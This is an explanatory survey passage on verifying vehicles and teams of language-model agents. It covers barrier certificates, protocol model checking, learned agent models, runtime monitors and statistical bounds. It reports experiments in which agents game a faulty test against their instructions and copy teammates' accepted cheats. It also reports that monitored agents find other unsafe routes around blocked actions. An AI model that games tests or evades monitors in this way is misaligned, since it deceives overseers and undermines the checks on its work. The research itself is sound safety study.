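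Bounds for a moving vehicle must hold at every time step. Dividing the permitted 5% equally among 100 steps would require 99.95% certainty at each step, and so at least 1,999 recorded runs. Geng and colleagues instead calculate separate bounds for different regions of the state space because, for example, a camera may be less accurate at high speed. They use these bounds in an ordinary reachability analysis, which gives a tube that contains the whole run with at least the chosen probability.

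This probability concerns the system's behaviour over time, unlike Hsieh's percentages. It applies only if the new run's starting state and perception errors come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so a change in the weather can invalidate it. The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on a one-tenth-scale racing car, each driving alone.

### Certificates instead of cells

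Another way to deal with infinitely many states is to divide them into finitely many cells and check the resulting finite model. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each car has four variables and the range of each variable is divided into 100 intervals, the model has 100 million cells for one car and 10¹⁶ for two.

Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, survey methods that avoid cells by using certificates. A barrier certificate is a function *B* that assigns a number to each state and meets three conditions:

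- *B* is negative in every starting state.
- *B* is zero or positive in every unsafe state.
- *B* never increases while the system runs.

*B* then stays negative, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. The argument has the same form as the inductive invariant argument for the trains.

Suppose a car brakes at 2 metres per second squared towards a stationary vehicle. Let *v* be its speed and *d* the remaining distance, and let *B* = *v*²/4 − *d*. In a collision *d* is zero, so *B* is zero or positive. During braking, *v*²/4 and *d* both decrease at the rate *v*, so *B* does not change. A car that starts with *v*²/4 less than *d* therefore never hits the other vehicle. At 6 metres per second, for example, it needs more than 9 metres. This result holds for infinitely many starting states and for any length of time.

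Such a function is hard to find, and a failed search does not show whether the system is safe. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a method that trains a neural network on sample states to serve as the certificate. A solver then uses the full mathematical model to check that the network meets the conditions in all states. If it does, the result is a proof, even though the network learned from samples. DryVR also learns from samples, but it cannot check its bound this way because it does not have the system's equations.

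Without a mathematical model, verifiers have to build certificates from data, and the guarantee depends on what else they know about the system. If they have only independent random samples, the guarantee comes with a confidence level and a permitted probability of error. If they also know a limit on how quickly the system's behaviour varies between nearby states, they can sample on a fine grid and draw conclusions about the states in between. For systems without randomness, the guarantee is then certain, but the number of samples again grows exponentially with the number of variables. Samari and colleagues note that both methods mainly suit simulators, because they need many separate runs.

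For large networks of agents, verifiers can construct a certificate for each subsystem and combine them, much as assume-guarantee reasoning combines results about individual agents. This works only if the subsystems' effects on one another are limited. In a platoon, for example, the method could fail if each vehicle reacted more strongly than the one ahead, because a small disturbance would grow as it passed down the line.

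## Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent usually comes with nothing comparable to the equations of motion, or at least the simulator, that engineers could start from to verify a vehicle. The agent is a program that gives a language model the text so far (instructions, incoming messages and the results of earlier actions) and carries out the action in the reply, such as editing a file or messaging another agent. The agent's local state is all of that text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of only 100 pieces, and the reply to each is partly random.

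Developers write an agent's instructions and tools, but not its local states and steps. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, observe that this state structure "is never written down". Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, call modelling such agents by hand "practically infeasible". A verifier therefore has to obtain a model before reducing it.

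Verification is easy when a language-model agent sees only the current state of a small, hand-written environment and always reacts to it in the same way, because a verifier can then record the agent's action in every reachable state. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses these recorded actions to turn the environment into a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability on each step, which a model checker can analyse exactly. But most agents remember earlier steps, so researchers instead check only the protocol around the agents, learn a model from recorded runs, or check messages while the agents are running.

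### Checking the protocol around the agents

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) verifies how a team coordinates, but not the quality of its work. A language model reads the task description and lists the agents, the resources that only one agent may use at a time, and the channels for each kind of message. It then writes a short program for each agent. Where an agent must make a judgement, such as approving a draft or requesting changes, the program allows either outcome.

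The model checker TLC explores every order of events and every outcome, by default with at most three messages waiting on a channel. It checks that the agents never get stuck, that no two of them hold the same resource, and that no locks or unread messages remain at the end. If TLC finds a violation, the language model uses the counterexample to repair the programs. In one recurring fault, a coordinator stops after the expected number of messages, but a worker whose tool call failed sends another one that no agent will read.

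The benchmark has 48 tasks with up to seven agents. The first version passed on 30 tasks, and the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The largest model had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

This is a proof about all runs of the protocol model within the bounds. It would carry over to the agents if the model allowed everything they can do, but it does not. The agents receive their programs only as instructions. A monitor rejects undeclared messages and controls the locks, but it does not enforce the order of steps. Two agents can therefore each wait for a message that the other should have sent first. The table shows the results of 432 runs for each arrangement, with agents based on GPT-5 mini, a small model. (In a livelock, agents stay active without getting anywhere. TLC did not check for this.)

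| How the agents coordinate | Deadlock or livelock | All objectives met |
|---|---|---|
| Shared chat only | 32.6% | 29.3% |
| Protocol in the instructions | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| Protocol in the instructions, with monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| A mediator handles all locks and messages | 4.5% | 44.7% |

Verification still helped. On 15 tasks with the same monitor, agents got stuck in 14.1% of runs with a verified protocol and in 31.1% with an unverified one. But when TLC ran out of time, the language model sometimes repaired the formal model by simplifying how agents retry failed actions, while the running system kept the full behaviour. The formal model then left out runs that the real team could produce.

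Many agent frameworks represent a workflow as a graph of steps. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph from four such frameworks and treats every path through it as possible, whatever the language model would choose. To check that every payment needs human approval, for example, it removes the approval steps and looks for a path that still reaches a payment. If there is none, no reply from the language model can trigger an unapproved payment. Agentproof checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second.

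This result covers all behaviour if the extracted graph matches the workflow that runs. The two may differ, because for one framework the program identifies human-approval steps partly by their names, and some frameworks let the graph change during a run. Agentproof also checks that every reachable step has a path to an exit. Passing this check proves less because it is a "some run" property, and the language model may never choose that path.

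A third system, described in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026), rules out deadlocks without a search by automatically deriving each agent's part from a description of the whole workflow. The paper leaves to future work how to treat language-model calls that never return.

### Learning a model from recorded runs

Cho and colleagues label each recorded message with an activity, such as "search" or "edit". Their learned model has an initial state, one state for each activity, and a step between two states wherever one activity directly followed the other. On twelve public datasets, the models had only 7 to 43 states.

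Suppose a refund agent always looks up the order, then pays if the customer sent a receipt and refuses otherwise. The learned model has a single state for "look up", so it also contains the run *no receipt*, *look up*, *pay*. This is a spurious counterexample, like those that merging states produced earlier. There is no full model in which to replay the run and expose it as spurious, so the verifier can only search the recordings for such a run or run the agent again.

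The learned model can also lack steps that the agent can take. It contains only what occurred in the recordings, and the program usually drops a step that occurred just once. Dropping rare steps is reasonable for predicting an agent's next action, which is one of the paper's aims, but a dangerous action may be one of those steps. The learned model is therefore neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation of the agent.

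ATLAS uses an algorithm that merges two points in the recordings only if what follows them is similar. With enough runs, it would keep the two kinds of "look up" separate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) tests whether knowing the previous state, in addition to the current one, helps predict the next. This test can detect the link between receipt and payment, but not if the agent always performs another step between looking up the order and deciding, because the receipt is then too far back.

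*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain of an agent's behaviour and uses it to monitor the agent while it runs. In one example, a simulated household agent must not stay out of the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The states record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of the 184 recorded steps that began with it in the kitchen and the stove off, so this transition gets a probability of about 17%. The model checker PRISM calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its instructions.

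PRISM proves its result for the fitted chain, but how well that chain describes the agent is a statistical question. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per task. For the household tasks, they calculate that a general guarantee of accuracy to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen states contain everything that affects the agent's next step.

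### How much a sample without failures proves

A verifier can also bound the failure rate without a chain. If *N* independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is at most 3/*N* with 95% confidence. When each run fails with probability *p*, all *N* succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), which is close to 3/*N* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A higher failure rate would produce a sample without failures less than 5% of the time.

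| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that failures occur in fewer than one run in a million would take about three million runs. Observing many different steps also takes more runs. According to a formula from Cho and colleagues, 693 runs are enough to see all 51 steps of one coding agent's model with 95% probability, if each step occurs in at least 1% of runs.

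The bound applies only to the conditions sampled. It does not cover a new version of the language model, different instructions or other teammates.

### Checking messages before delivery

Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, place a program between negotiating agents to check each message before delivering it. If a message breaks a rule, the program returns it to its sender. In bargaining, for example, turn numbers must increase by one and the deadline must never change. In an auction, only the auctioneer may see a bid before bidding closes.

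Each check covers a single run up to the latest message. The program blocks violations, so the rules it checks hold in every run, but the checks don't establish how a negotiation will end. Albayaydh and Zhao point out that this is a much weaker guarantee than a proof over the full state space.

The tests used two Llama models, with 30 negotiations per condition. Without a message format, 27 negotiations succeeded with the smaller model and 28 with the larger. On closer reading, two of the smaller model's three failures had reached agreement. With a format, all 30 succeeded for both models, with or without the checks. Thirty successes out of 30 are still consistent with a failure rate of 9.5%, so a difference between 30 successes and 29 would mean little. The checks did make the outcomes more uniform, especially for the smaller model.

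A checker that sees only messages cannot tell whether an agent in the auction bids its true value, because no message contains that value. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid exactly what the item is worth to the bidder. The item was worth 90 to one agent and 65 and 40 to the others. The agent that valued it most won every time with both models. As that agent, the larger model bid exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while the smaller model did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. If the others bid truthfully, any bid above 65 wins at the same price, so these deviations cost the agent nothing, though they might cost it money if the agents' values were closer together.

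### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

A verifier who learns a model of one agent and combines several copies assumes that agents behave in a group as they do alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this assumption in 17 experiments. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited tailoring a program to the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

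When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

The teammate's cheat was not the only difference between the conditions behind these two figures, because the team agents had also read a sentence saying that the system accepts any program that passes the visible tests. That sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was absent. A cleaner comparison varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

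| Language model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single cheat still has a large effect, and rejecting it gave limited protection. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. By the rule above, its cheating rate could still be as high as 3.5%. Most of the experiments used six runs on each of 14 problems. If this one did too, and behaviour depends mainly on the problem, the 84 cases amount to only 14 independent observations, and the rate on new problems of the same kind could be as high as 19%.

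A model fitted to single agents can greatly underestimate how often a team cheats. If one agent in a team of four has just had a cheat accepted, and the other three each cheat with probability 7%, as they do alone, the probability that all three cheat is 0.07³, or about 0.03%. If each instead cheats with probability 94%, it is 83%. Recording more single agents would only make the 7% estimate more precise, because none of those runs contains a teammate's accepted cheat.

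Combining agent models is still valid in principle. Reading the shared record can be modeled like any other event, and a correct model of the agent would include its response to everything the record might contain. The fitted model lacks those responses because nobody sampled them. Assume-guarantee reasoning must also cover these possibilities, so its assumption about an agent's teammates has to allow for cheating.

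Recording whole teams solves this problem but yields far fewer observations for the same amount of computation, because each team run counts as only one. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. Without warnings from honest agents, the share of the other agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. For a question about whole networks, this experiment provides only 12 observations, even though it includes 3,072 agents. If none of the 12 networks had shown a certain failure, its rate could still be 22%. Results also varied greatly between tasks, and on the second problem no other agent copied the cheat.

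Evidence from outside such experiments is harder to interpret. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes undesired behaviour that seems to have spread among a swarm of agents through a message board. The agents probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another. Vaid avoided this problem in most experiments by choosing what each agent saw.

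### Limits that hold whatever the agents do

Some agents change their behaviour in a group, which is a strong reason to check the system around them. If a payment tool works only after a human has approved the payment, no message from another agent can make it work without that approval. The verifier needs no model of the agent, because the proof covers every action the interface permits.

Xia and colleagues' experiments support this for locks, which their system enforced directly. With the monitor or the mediator, no agent used a resource that another had locked. Agents that coordinated only by chat did so 879 times with GPT-5 mini and 1,540 times with the weaker GPT-5 nano.

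Such limits cover only actions the interface can distinguish. In Vaid's experiments, a cheating agent could submit an ordinary-looking program through the tool it was supposed to use. Write protection would stop agents from changing the test files, but not from writing a program that recognises the faulty test. Vaid therefore suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

The main objection is that agents can stay within their limits and still do the task badly. An agent that does nothing breaks no rule about what must never happen, just as a system without requests satisfies "every request leads to a grant". Stricter control can also prevent useful work. In Xia and colleagues' comparison, teams with the mediator had the fewest deadlocks but met all their objectives in only 44.7% of runs, because the mediator could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

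Wang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in household tasks.

| Monitoring | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent, strictest threshold | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent, same threshold | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) call this drawback the "verifier tax" in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. They report a study of agents that carry out customer transactions, in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. This is a single study, which Dantas and colleagues say others need to replicate. It is evidence against blocking individual actions, not against limits in general. A path check like Agentproof's covers every route to a forbidden step, if the developer has identified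 all the steps that need protection.

Identifying and formalising those requirements is unreliable. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the right meaning only 25% to 34% of the time. A verifier that uses a wrong translation can produce a correct proof of a limit that holds in every run, yet the agents may still do what the developer meant to prevent.
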